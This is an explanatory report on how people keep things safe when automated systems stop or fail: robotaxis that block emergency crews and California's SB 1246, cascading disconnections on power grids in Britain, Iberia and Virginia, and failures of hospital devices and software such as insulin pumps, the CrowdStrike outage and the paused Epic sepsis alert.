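Even so, all four powers are limited in this situation because they take time to use. A crew in a moving engine has to notice that the car won't give way, then call the company or send someone out to the car. Even if a remote worker answers within 30 seconds and needs only another 30 to act, the engine loses a minute that an ordinary driver would have saved by backing up. The better remedy is a car that recognises the engine and gets out of its way, which the federal safety regulator asked developers for in July.

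### Texas and Germany

In June, between the two incidents, EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that new Texas regulations would require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. The plans resemble California's. They would help an officer dealing with a stationary car, as on 1 March, more than a fire crew that needs a car to give way without instructions, as in September.

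Germany's remote supervisor has a similar role to California's remote operator, but the German supervisor considers whether the vehicle can safely drive on, while California's operator must be able to move it as an official directs. In Germany, a police officer who wants a lane cleared at once may therefore have to wait until the supervisor is sure the manoeuvre is safe.

California's operator could face the same conflict. The operator can see internal faults that the officer can't, but may not see a person standing beside a wheel who is visible to the officer on the street. Each should therefore be able to veto a movement the other proposes, unless leaving the car in place would be more dangerous.

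### Who should clear the car

California's cities complain that a company can leave its car in the road and let public employees deal with it. Conklin (2026), writing for the cities' lobbying group in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, pointed out that the law then in force did not require companies to provide help at the scene. San Francisco's head of emergency management had already made the same complaint after the December power cut.

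The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association replied that companies had devoted significant resources to training police and firefighters, and that legislators should wait to see how the July 2026 rules worked. A practical argument for letting crews move cars is that they are already there. If an officer can clear a lane in two minutes and the company's nearest technician is 20 minutes away, waiting for the technician keeps the lane blocked at least 18 minutes longer.

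That argument justifies giving crews the power to move a car, but not relying on them to do it. An officer who spends two minutes moving a robotaxi at a shooting is not helping the victims during that time. A company also has less reason to pay for technicians if public crews do the work for free. Waymo says responders moved a car only twice during that power cut in San Francisco, so the burden may be smaller than the cities suggest, though this count doesn't include the time responders spent on the phone.

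The California Legislature sided partly with the cities. The governor signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), companies will have to:

- send a *local incident technician* immediately after a crash or other incident, or when an emergency official asks for one;
- tell local authorities and dispatchers where their cars are, and in what condition, during a fleetwide failure that may create a hazard;
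- send technicians, where appropriate, to affected cars that remote staff cannot recover;
- give the DMV quarterly data on response times, from which the department will publish summary statistics.

Much of the dispute over the bill concerned deadlines. A May draft would have required a company to clear a drivable car within 5 minutes and any other car within 30. The committee's analysis called a fixed arrival time for technicians unreasonable, because traffic is unpredictable and drivers in Los Angeles lose an average of 87 hours a year to congestion. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) criticized an earlier draft as too rigid and prescriptive. The final law leaves the DMV to adopt guidelines on "reasonable response times".

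The committee was right that a technician cannot always arrive in five minutes. But a company chooses where it operates and how many technicians it employs, so it is partly responsible for delays caused by bad traffic. A target such as reaching 90 per cent of calls within 15 minutes would allow for the worst evenings and still show which companies were understaffed.

City attorneys and county counsel will be able to sue over some violations. The penalties apply when a car blocks first responders during an emergency for more than 30 minutes, according to Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. That threshold would cover the 40-minute ambulance delay reported in San Francisco, but not the Austin shooting. The company would owe nothing under this penalty for a ten-minute delay, which can kill a patient whose heart has stopped.

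The May draft also required one remote worker for every five passenger vehicles. Waymo would need 600 workers if all 3,000 of its vehicles were running, and it had roughly 70 on duty. The committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person can best supervise five to seven automated vehicles. But they studied people who watch vehicles continuously, so the ratio may be far too strict for Waymo's workers, who answer requests.

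SB 1246 as enacted requires enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, and enough communications capacity for the busiest period in the company's own planning. These requirements are closer to what a fire crew needs than a staffing ratio would be. But the staffing duty does not apply when wider telecommunications failures outside the company's control cut off the car, which could happen in a major earthquake. Crews would then need a way to move the car without the company's help.

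### Misuse, liability and strangers

Some people below the rank of senior commander could close an area to a fleet. Any dispatcher or police officer can already send a geofencing message, and in 2028 SB 1246 extends its emergency provisions to traffic and parking enforcement staff. A city that dislikes robotaxis could be tempted to declare emergencies repeatedly.

The law contains some safeguards against this. An emergency must be sudden, unexpected and in need of immediate action, so a planned parade would not qualify. The official must base the duration on a reasonable assessment of the emergency and may extend it only where necessary. The California DMV also changed its definition of an avoidance area to match the statute, after commenters objected that its draft went further than the legislature had. Still, the section sets no maximum size or duration for an avoidance area and provides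 no review by a second official. Publishing each message after the emergency, with its area and duration, would make a pattern of misuse visible.

Another danger is that a company could receive a false message. The law lets officials use any common means of communication and doesn't specify how a company should confirm who sent a message. Companies and agencies can settle this during the 30 business days of preparation, for example by accepting messages only from registered accounts or by calling the dispatch centre back. The check has to be quick because the company still has only two minutes to instruct its cars.

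Officers may also worry about being sued if they drive a robotaxi and hit someone. The section requires companies to train police and firefighters on the override, but it does not assign liability for a crash that happens while they are using it. Other laws may protect an officer who acts reasonably. A department should ask its lawyers about this before an emergency, since an officer who fears a lawsuit may leave the car where it is.

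Making the override easy for police and firefighters to use can also make it easier for others to misuse. Companies must publish their plans, including instructions for moving a car that has an override, so thieves, pranksters and protesters can read them too. The DMV requires cars to meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks and false control commands, but the law does not specify how an override should distinguish a firefighter from anyone else.

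The remote operator could unlock the controls after speaking to the officer. This keeps strangers out but fails if the network is down. A physical key held by police and fire crews would work without a connection, though someone could steal or copy it. Using remote unlocking normally and a key as the backup would cover both situations, provided that the car records each use and moves only at walking pace when operated with the key.

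For a car without a steering wheel, SB 1246 requires remote staff to be able to put it in neutral so that a crew can push it, and also to move it as directed or turn it off. The neutral setting is a sensible minimum, but it depends on the same remote link. In June, the committee considered a draft that would have required a manual override in every commercial car. Its analysis warned that federal law might bar the state from setting that design standard, and Covington raises the same doubt about the voice link that California already requires. Zoox and other makers of cars without steering wheels could avoid the legal question by voluntarily fitting a release on the car itself, so that a fire crew can push a stalled car aside when remote staff don't answer.

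## Keeping the power grid stable when machines disconnect

When a generator or a data centre disconnects from the power grid to protect itself, everything still connected has to absorb the change in supply or demand. If other machines then disconnect for the same reason, a fault lasting a fraction of a second can lead to a blackout.

### Why supply and demand must match within seconds

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce as much power as customers use at every moment. The frequency of the alternating current, which should be close to 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, shows whether supply matches demand. If a power station stops, the spinning rotors of the other generators supply the missing power at first, which slows them down and lowers the frequency. If a large customer disconnects, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

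Before any reserve responds, the frequency changes at a rate of

df/dt = f₀ΔP / 2E

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the imbalance in megawatts (MW), and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 50 Hz grid stores 200,000 megawatt-seconds and loses 1,000 MW of generation. The frequency falls by 0.125 Hz a second and reaches 49 Hz after 8 seconds. Now suppose that small generators supplying another 1,000 MW disconnect at 49.5 Hz. They leave after 4 seconds, the fall becomes twice as fast, and the grid reaches 49 Hz after only 6 seconds. Each small generator has protected itself, but together they have doubled the shortage.

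Grid operators keep reserves for the largest loss they consider credible. If a bigger loss occurs, relays automatically cut off some customers to save the rest of the system.

Voltage also has to stay within limits, and it depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment and the electric and magnetic fields around it without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and generators can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. When a generator disconnects, the grid may therefore lose the voltage control it provided.

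### Solar inverters in California, 2016

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire spread towards four high-voltage lines in southern California. Faults on the lines led to the loss of nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation, according to National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages*. The loss occurred at the inverters, which convert the solar panels' direct current into alternating current.

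ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW of Solar* gives two reasons why solar inverters stopped. Some measured the frequency almost instantaneously during the disturbance and got a wrong value, so they needed a slower, more reliable measurement. Others measured the voltage correctly but were set to stop whenever it left the range from 0.9 to 1.1 times normal, which was too narrow.

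The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, investigated the event and alerted the industry to the inverter settings, but the problem continued. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, by WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, lists losses of 1,046, 532 and 698 MW in three disturbances between March and May 2024. In each case, the grid's own protection had properly cleared the original fault.

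### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At about 4:52 p.m. lightning struck a transmission line. The fault was routine and soon over, but about 150 MW of small generators on local networks disconnected immediately. At almost the same time, the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas power station stopped supplying power because of technical problems. The frequency fell, which made more small generators disconnect, and the combined loss exceeded the reserves.

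Relays then cut off more than 1 million customers, according to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) from Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator. The disconnections worked, and the system was back to normal within 45 minutes. The companies responsible for Hornsea 1 and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million to an industry redress fund.

Train passengers waited longer. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) found that the grid frequency fell to 48.8 Hz and stayed below 49 Hz for about 33 seconds. Most trains kept running, but 29 trains of two related Siemens-built classes shut down within a fifth of a second of the frequency reaching 49 Hz. Drivers restarted 7 of them, and the other 22 had to wait for a technician with a laptop.

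The difference was a software update. With the older version, a driver could clear the shutdown by resetting the train's battery supply. Siemens had worried that a driver might do this without knowing about a dangerous electrical fault and restore power to damaged equipment, so the newer version locked the train out until a technician had examined it. This was a sensible precaution against fire, but Siemens had also applied it to low supply frequency.

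Unlike damage to a component, low frequency is dangerous only while it lasts, because the danger is interference with signalling circuits. The train could therefore have restarted by itself once the frequency recovered. Low frequency also affects every train at once. A company can send a technician to one broken train fairly quickly, but here it had 18 technicians available at first for 22 trains, some of which were hard to reach. The network cancelled 371 trains and cut short 220 more. Siemens accepted that the permanent lock-out was a mistake and agreed to change the software.

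The number of trains affected is uncertain. A government committee's interim report, quoted by Resilience First (2019), gives 60 shutdowns, about half of which drivers cleared. The rail regulator's conclusion mentions 30 trains that needed a technician, not 22. In every account, a disturbance of less than a minute left many trains unable to move without outside help.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

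The Iberian blackout began with excessive voltage, unlike the British emergency, which began with too little generation. The usual emergency measure could not stop the blackout.

During the half-hour before the collapse, operators in Spain and France damped power swings across the European grid by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting some lines, but these steps raised the voltage. Large Spanish renewable plants then reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less of it and the voltage rose further.

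The table uses the times in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and the account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 p.m. | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
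| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The three large trips removed 2,010 MW, only about 8 per cent of the 25,638 MW of Spanish demand that Digital Substation gives as the load lost in the blackout. The trips did their damage by raising the voltage. Each group of plants had been absorbing reactive power, so when it disconnected, the voltage rose and made the next group trip.

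Automatic relays in both countries cut off customers when the frequency fell, as they were designed to do. Cutting off customers had saved the British grid in 2019, but it did not correct the high voltage in Spain. It can make high voltage worse, because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that, in the expert panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of the European grid even when the grid stored much more energy in its rotors. The simulations therefore do not support some commentators' view that a shortage of heavy spinning generators was to blame. Solar and wind plants, which some commentators also blamed, did contribute, but largely because the rules did not require them to control voltage, which they can do. The Spanish grid operator had been waiting for the regulator to approve a change. Several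 conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

Restarting the grid took until 12:22 a.m. in Portugal and about 4 a.m. in Spain. Attempts to restart several Spanish regions from their own power stations failed, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Telephone links to some generators and local network companies also failed. The panel recommends testing every three years whether power stations can start without outside power, and giving key sites at least 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public networks.

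### Data centres near Washington, DC

Large customers can cause the opposite problem when they disconnect, because they leave the grid with more power than is being used. On 10 July 2024, a failed component short-circuited a 230-kilovolt (kV) line in Virginia, in an area with many data centres. The line's controls tried to switch it back on three times from each end, but the fault remained. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power.

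None of the dips lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and all six together lasted about a third of a second. But many data centres switch to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three within a minute. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and at that point 1,260 MW of demand left the grid. It stayed off for hours because staff had to reconnect the sites by hand.

The line's controls and the data centres' controls each worked as intended, but together they turned one fault into a large disconnection. If the line had waited until a minute after the first dip to start its second round of attempts, and another minute to start its third, no minute would have contained three dips. However, these delays would slow the line's return to service whenever a fault clears by itself.

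The 2024 event did not endanger the grid. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage down. A much larger event occurred in the same area on 22 July 2026, when a line failed in northern Virginia and 2,970 MW of data centres disconnected, according to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which made another 1,099 MW disconnect, much as earlier disconnections in Spain had caused more generators to disconnect.

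PJM's total load fell by 3,779 MW, or nearly 4 per cent. That is less than the two waves combined, perhaps because some load had already returned. Operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes. They might have found it harder on a mild night, when many generators are already running at their minimum output.

### What a ride-through requirement does

The remedy is to make ride-through compulsory. A *ride-through curve* sets how long a machine must stay connected at each voltage or frequency. The machine may disconnect only when conditions fall outside the curve. The limits vary between countries and types of equipment, so the curve below is an invented example.

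| Voltage as a share of normal | Stay connected for at least |
|---|---|
| 110 to 120% | 1 second |
| 90 to 110% | No time limit |
| 50 to 90% | 2 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.15 seconds |

In the July 2024 event, the voltage fell as low as 25 per cent of normal, and the longest dip lasted 0.066 seconds. A dip of that depth and length lies inside the curve, so a data centre would have had to stay connected. If the grid's protection had failed and the dip had lasted 0.3 seconds, the data centre would have been allowed to disconnect.

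The curve would still not have prevented most of the loss, because each dip was within its limits and the sites disconnected after three dips. A requirement must therefore also state how many dips in a row a machine has to tolerate and how soon it has to start drawing power from the grid again.

A requirement to stay connected can also fail if its voltage limit is too close to the highest voltage the grid is allowed to reach. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left a margin of 5 kV for some plants and none for others. The panel recommends that Spain keep to the usual European ceiling of 420 kV, which would widen the margin to at least 15 kV.

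Whether a plant disconnects also depends on where its protection measures the voltage. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on the 400 kV grid was 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which is 4.5 per cent above normal and 17 kV below the lower of the two limits. But the protection that tripped was measuring the transformer's other side, which normally runs at 220 kV, and the voltage there had risen too far. A plant can therefore meet a limit at the point where it joins the grid and still disconnect because a relay a few metres away measures too high a voltage.

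The railway standard that applied to Britain's trains allows the supply frequency to drop to 47 Hz, but a note in it requires trains to operate normally only between 49 and 51 Hz. At 48.8 Hz, both the supply and the trains that disconnected their motors complied with the standard. A ride-through requirement prevents this mismatch by making equipment keep operating across at least the full frequency range allowed on the grid.

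### Whether riding through damages equipment

Owners object that they disconnect to protect expensive hardware. When the voltage falls, many power supplies draw more current to deliver the same power, and the extra current heats them. High voltage can destroy electronic components. A data centre also has to keep its cooling running, and its batteries last only long enough to cover a short disturbance or start a generator. Switching to backup power after several dips is a reasonable way to avoid running out of battery power.

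The objection is sound for disturbances that the equipment cannot survive, and a well-drawn curve lets machines disconnect in those cases. It is weaker for the events described here, because many machines disconnected well before that point. In Spain, the panel found that some plants were set to trip below the required voltage, and that others tripped instantly instead of allowing time for the voltage to recover. The Californian inverters misread the frequency and disconnected in response to a danger that did not exist.

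Data centres can also ride through a voltage dip without exposing their computers to it. In a common design, batteries supply the computers for the fraction of a second that the dip lasts, and the site then returns to the grid automatically. Other sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch those sites back by hand. Both designs protect the computers, but only the first returns the load to the grid promptly. The load's return also needs limits, because 1,000 MW reconnecting at once would cause another sudden imbalance.

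Owners have little reason to make these changes unless they are required to, because the grid operator and its other customers bear the risk. A data centre that switches to backup power keeps its customers' work running, and Power Magazine points out that the site's own event log does not record the trouble this causes on the grid as a problem.

Equipment already in service is the hardest case because its owner may have to replace it to meet a new standard for staying connected during grid disturbances. It would be fair to exempt equipment whose hardware cannot meet the standard, but owners should have to prove this with test results, and grid operators should treat the exempt machines as likely to disconnect at the same time.

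### NERC's warnings about large loads

NERC's findings on data centres have become more urgent since 2025. After a first alert, it found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for handling large computing loads. In January 2026 it published a review of cryptocurrency mines that cut their demand during voltage dips. On 4 May it issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). This was the third alert at that level in NERC's 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

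The alert sets out seven actions for grid companies. Among other things, they should:

- collect each site's trip settings and include them in their computer models;
- work out which faults could make many sites leave together;
- test new sites, where possible, with the voltage 10 per cent above and below normal and the computers running;
- install recorders that capture what a site does during a disturbance;
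- set up direct communication between control rooms and the sites.

They should also work with customers to improve ride-through as far as the equipment allows. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), preparation matters because these losses happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

The alert requires grid companies to report on their progress, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the recommended actions. The alert also does not bind the data centres, which control the settings that matter most, because they are not yet subject to NERC's standards.

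Federal regulators have started to close the second gap. On 16 July 2026, six days before the 3,800 MW event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of the year. PJM expects the ride-through requirements to follow in 2027. Until then, grid companies can write ride-through into the terms for connecting new sites, which is cheaper than changing the sites afterwards.

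### When control-room software stops

Software that helps people run a grid can fail without disconnecting anything. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working and its operators did not notice. The regional coordinator's *state estimator*, a program that works out the condition of the whole network from scattered measurements, was also out of use. Operators therefore did not see that conditions on the grid were getting worse, and later that day a blackout spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

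The alarm failure was dangerous because operators see no alarms whether the grid is healthy or the alarm system has failed. Designers can prevent this confusion by having the software send a regular signal to a separate device, which sounds its own alarm if the signal stops. Operators also need a rule for what to do next, such as phoning neighbouring control rooms and postponing planned work until the display works again.

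An AI model in a control room needs the same arrangements, and the right fallback depends on what the model does. If it only forecasts demand or recommends a step, operators can switch it off and carry on, provided they still practise working without it. If it operates equipment, handing the job back to people may be too slow. The Spanish blackout involved no such model, but it shows how little time operators can have. Spain's operators connected *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 p.m. about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and they could not add the rest before the collapse a minute later. When a task must be done that quickly, the fallback should be a simpler automatic control, such as a relay that connects a reactor whenever the voltage passes a fixed limit.

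## Keeping patients safe when medical devices and hospital AI stop

When a ventilator stops, staff have to replace it before the lack of oxygen harms the patient. The patient has no other machine to rely on, whereas the rest of a power grid can usually cover the loss of a generator for a few seconds. Other hospital systems can stop for a day with little effect, so each system needs a plan based on how soon a stoppage would harm patients.

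### How soon harm begins

| Use | Typical time until harm | What has to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | Minutes or less | A person squeezing a breathing bag, then a spare ventilator |
| Infusion of a drug that maintains blood pressure | Minutes or less | A second pump, already loaded with the drug |
| Insulin delivery in type 1 diabetes | Hours | A preset dose from the pump, or injections |
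| Risk alerts and AI reading of scans | Hours to days | Nurses' regular checks, and doctors who read the scans unaided |

The order can change with the patient and the task. Software that moves suspected strokes to the front of a radiologist's queue belongs near the top, because a stroke destroys brain tissue every minute.

It also matters how many devices fail at once. Squeezing a breathing bag occupies one person per patient. A ward with eight trained staff can easily handle one stopped ventilator, but if an electrical fault stops 12, four patients get no help at first.

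### What a closed-loop device should do when it stops

Many medical devices give a fixed treatment until somebody changes the setting. A *closed-loop device* measures the patient and adjusts the treatment itself. It has a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator such as a pump. For example, an infusion system can read a patient's blood pressure and change the rate of a drug to keep the pressure on target.

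The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on these devices, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for such controllers. Both use the term *fallback mode* for the state a device falls back to after a fault. The FDA recommends following the standard's clause on fallback modes, but its guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may meet the law in another way.

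Under the guidance, a device should:

- detect unsafe conditions and have a procedure that protects the patient;
- tell the user that it has changed mode, why, and how to intervene;
- leave the user free to take over the treatment safely;
- allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls;
- record the change of mode for later investigation.

Manufacturers should also verify that users can do the tasks the fallback mode leaves to them. For example, a fallback that requires a nurse to act within two minutes may not protect the patient if the nurse needs five.

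The FDA gives the example of a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump alerts the user and continues at a preset dose. Its screen shows how much drug the patient has received, recent vital signs and the reason for the change. Before automatic control resumes, the pump prompts the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime, because that treatment and the pump's dose together could exceed a safe amount.

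Choosing the preset dose is difficult. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pump starts at 5 micrograms a minute and raises the dose to 12 as the patient gets sicker. Falling back to 5 could make the patient's blood pressure collapse. Holding the dose at 12 is better if the sensor has come loose, but not if ten minutes of falsely low readings had driven the dose up. The average dose over the past hour, with an upper limit, would be a reasonable compromise until a nurse arrives.

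The nurse may also find that the patient is sicker than expected. The FDA warns that automatic adjustments can hold a measurement steady while the patient deteriorates, so the alarm on the bedside monitor never sounds. A device should therefore show a rising dose clearly and warn the user as it approaches its limit, before automatic control has to stop.

### When an insulin pump leaves automatic mode

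People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood glucose, and too little can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. A *hybrid closed-loop* pump uses a glucose sensor to adjust the background supply of insulin. It is called hybrid because the user must still count and enter the carbohydrates in each meal, as *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* explains.

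When the pump leaves automatic mode, it can keep delivering background insulin at a preprogrammed rate, like the drug pump in FDA's example. But that rate no longer adjusts to the user's glucose. The user has to check their glucose, decide whether to take a correction dose, and fix whatever ended automatic mode. The conditions that end automatic mode differ between systems, so someone who changes pumps has to learn a new set.

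Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first such pump on the market, has a protective function that also works in manual mode. *Current Diabetes Technology* describes how the pump stops insulin up to 30 minutes before glucose reaches a preset low, then restarts it automatically when glucose recovers. The automatic restart is important because a pause that lasted all night would make glucose dangerously high.

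Keeping the 670G in automatic mode meant calibrating its sensor against a drop of blood from the finger two to four times a day, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. A user who tired of the calibrations and alerts could leave the pump in manual mode.

Such a user loses a moderate benefit. *New closed-loop insulin systems* summarises a three-month study of the 670G, in which the share of time in the target glucose range rose from 60 to 67 per cent in 30 adolescents and from 69 to 74 per cent in 94 adults. That is about 1.7 extra hours a day for the adolescents and 1.2 for the adults. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from the attention participants received.

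A later trial, FLAIR, compared the 670G in adolescents and young adults with its successor, the 780G, which also gives correction doses automatically. Users of the 780G spent more time in the target range and about the same time with low glucose, and they received fewer alerts. Fewer interruptions should make people less likely to abandon the automatic mode, but the number of alerts does not measure how many people stopped using it.

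A manufacturer measuring how much time users spend in automatic mode should include those who abandoned it. If 30 of every 100 users abandon automatic mode and the other 70 spend 90 per cent of their time in it, the average for all 100 is 63 per cent. Counting only active users would give 90 per cent.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Unlike a faulty pump, which usually affects one patient, a faulty software update can affect hundreds of hospitals. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each computer by hand because they could not install the fix over the internet.

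In such an outage, the order of repairs matters. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 crashed computers and 25 technicians, and each repair takes 15 minutes. Repairing them all takes 50 hours. If the technicians start with the 200 computers in intensive care, the operating theatres and the emergency department, those will be working within two hours. The hospital needs to list these priority computers before an outage and keep the list on paper.

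Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the disruption from outside the hospitals. The team, mostly from the University of California, San Diego, was already scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks. They checked the addresses every three hours and the connections hospitals use to exchange patient records every two and a half hours. They counted a disruption when the number of responding addresses was at least two standard deviations outside its usual range, or when a record connection stopped responding.

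Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34 per cent) showed a disruption. The address scans alone found 460 of them, the record connections alone found 206, and both methods found 93. The team then tried to work out what 1,098 disrupted services did, for example by visiting their web pages and reading the code.

| Kind of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | 239 | Access to health records and scans, fetal monitoring |
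| Operational | 169 | Staff rotas, networked printers |
| Research | 58 | Databases for clinical trials |
| Not relevant or not identified | 631 | Donation pages, software under test |

About 58 per cent of disruptions ended within six hours, but 8 per cent lasted more than 48 hours. The paper describes these as shares of services, although the numbers match the 553 hospitals that the address scans flagged. The scans were hours apart, so the team could miss brief outages and the recovery times are approximate.

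The study cannot show how many patients came to harm, because it did not measure patient outcomes. Doctors inside the hospital can still have the records when an outside connection fails, and an internal system can fail without any sign on the public internet. The 239 patient-facing services also include appointment-booking websites, which are much less urgent than fetal monitoring.

Some of the disruptions may have had other causes, though the update probably caused most of the failed record connections that day. Connections failed about six times a day in the two weeks before the update and 128 times on the day itself. The study covered only organisations that use Epic's record software, so the 34 per cent figure may not apply to other hospitals.

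### Switching off a sepsis alert

Hospitals also stop software on purpose. The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. According to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score runs from 0 to 100, and the hospital sent an alert when it reached 6. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported getting far too many.

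Sepsis alerts also rose at hospitals other than Michigan's. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though patient numbers fell by 35 per cent. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

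There are two explanations for the increase. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call Michigan's alerts spurious and blame *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the patients it is later used on. A fever that had often pointed to a bacterial infection could now mean COVID-19. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more likely to trigger an alert correctly. They did not test the model's accuracy, so the rise does not prove that the extra alerts were false. But even correct alerts can be too many for a ward's nurses to act on.

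None of these accounts mentions a replacement for the alert. Staff still had their own observations and laboratory tests. They could also have used the simple rules from older warning systems, such as checks of temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cells.

The pause probably did less harm than pausing a better model would have. NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute, summarises an earlier evaluation at Michigan that covered 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67 per cent. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in two county emergency departments in 2023, the alert caught 14.7 per cent of cases within a six-hour window and typically arrived no earlier than the sepsis itself. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that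 a second version still produced many false alerts across four health systems.

Still, pausing the alert may have harmed some patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19 per cent lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced a sepsis alert. Those studies covered many different systems in emergency departments, and hospitals often improve other parts of sepsis care when they introduce an alert. The results are a reason to replace a paused alert with something simpler, but they are weak evidence that Michigan's patients lost a benefit of that size.

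A hospital can pause a model's alerts while the model keeps running in the background. Staff can then compare its scores with later diagnoses to decide when to turn the alerts back on. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this kind of silent trial before using a model in a new setting, and it works equally well before a restart.

Nurses noticed Michigan's problem because the model sent too many alerts, but a model that sends too few gives them nothing to complain about. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement to the letter describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when the software storing patients' data changed. Hospitals should therefore investigate an unexplained fall in alerts as readily as a rise.

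### Whether doctors lose skill

If the fallback for an AI tool is a doctor, that fallback is only as good as the doctor's unaided skill. The FDA lists *skill degradation* among the hazards of automation, and a Polish colonoscopy study published in 2025 offers some evidence that it happens.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at procedures performed without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

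| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall in detection. Doctors may have used the software for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for the unaided procedures. Detection rates may also vary with the season or may already have been falling.

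Patient mix alone could explain the fall in detection only if it had changed a great deal. If, for example, doctors find adenomas in 35 per cent of high-risk patients and 15 per cent of low-risk ones, the high-risk share would have to drop from roughly 67 to 37 per cent. A change that large should be visible in the patients' records, and the fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured. Smaller unrecorded differences could still account for part of the fall. The study also lasted only a few months, so it cannot show whether the skill returns with practice.

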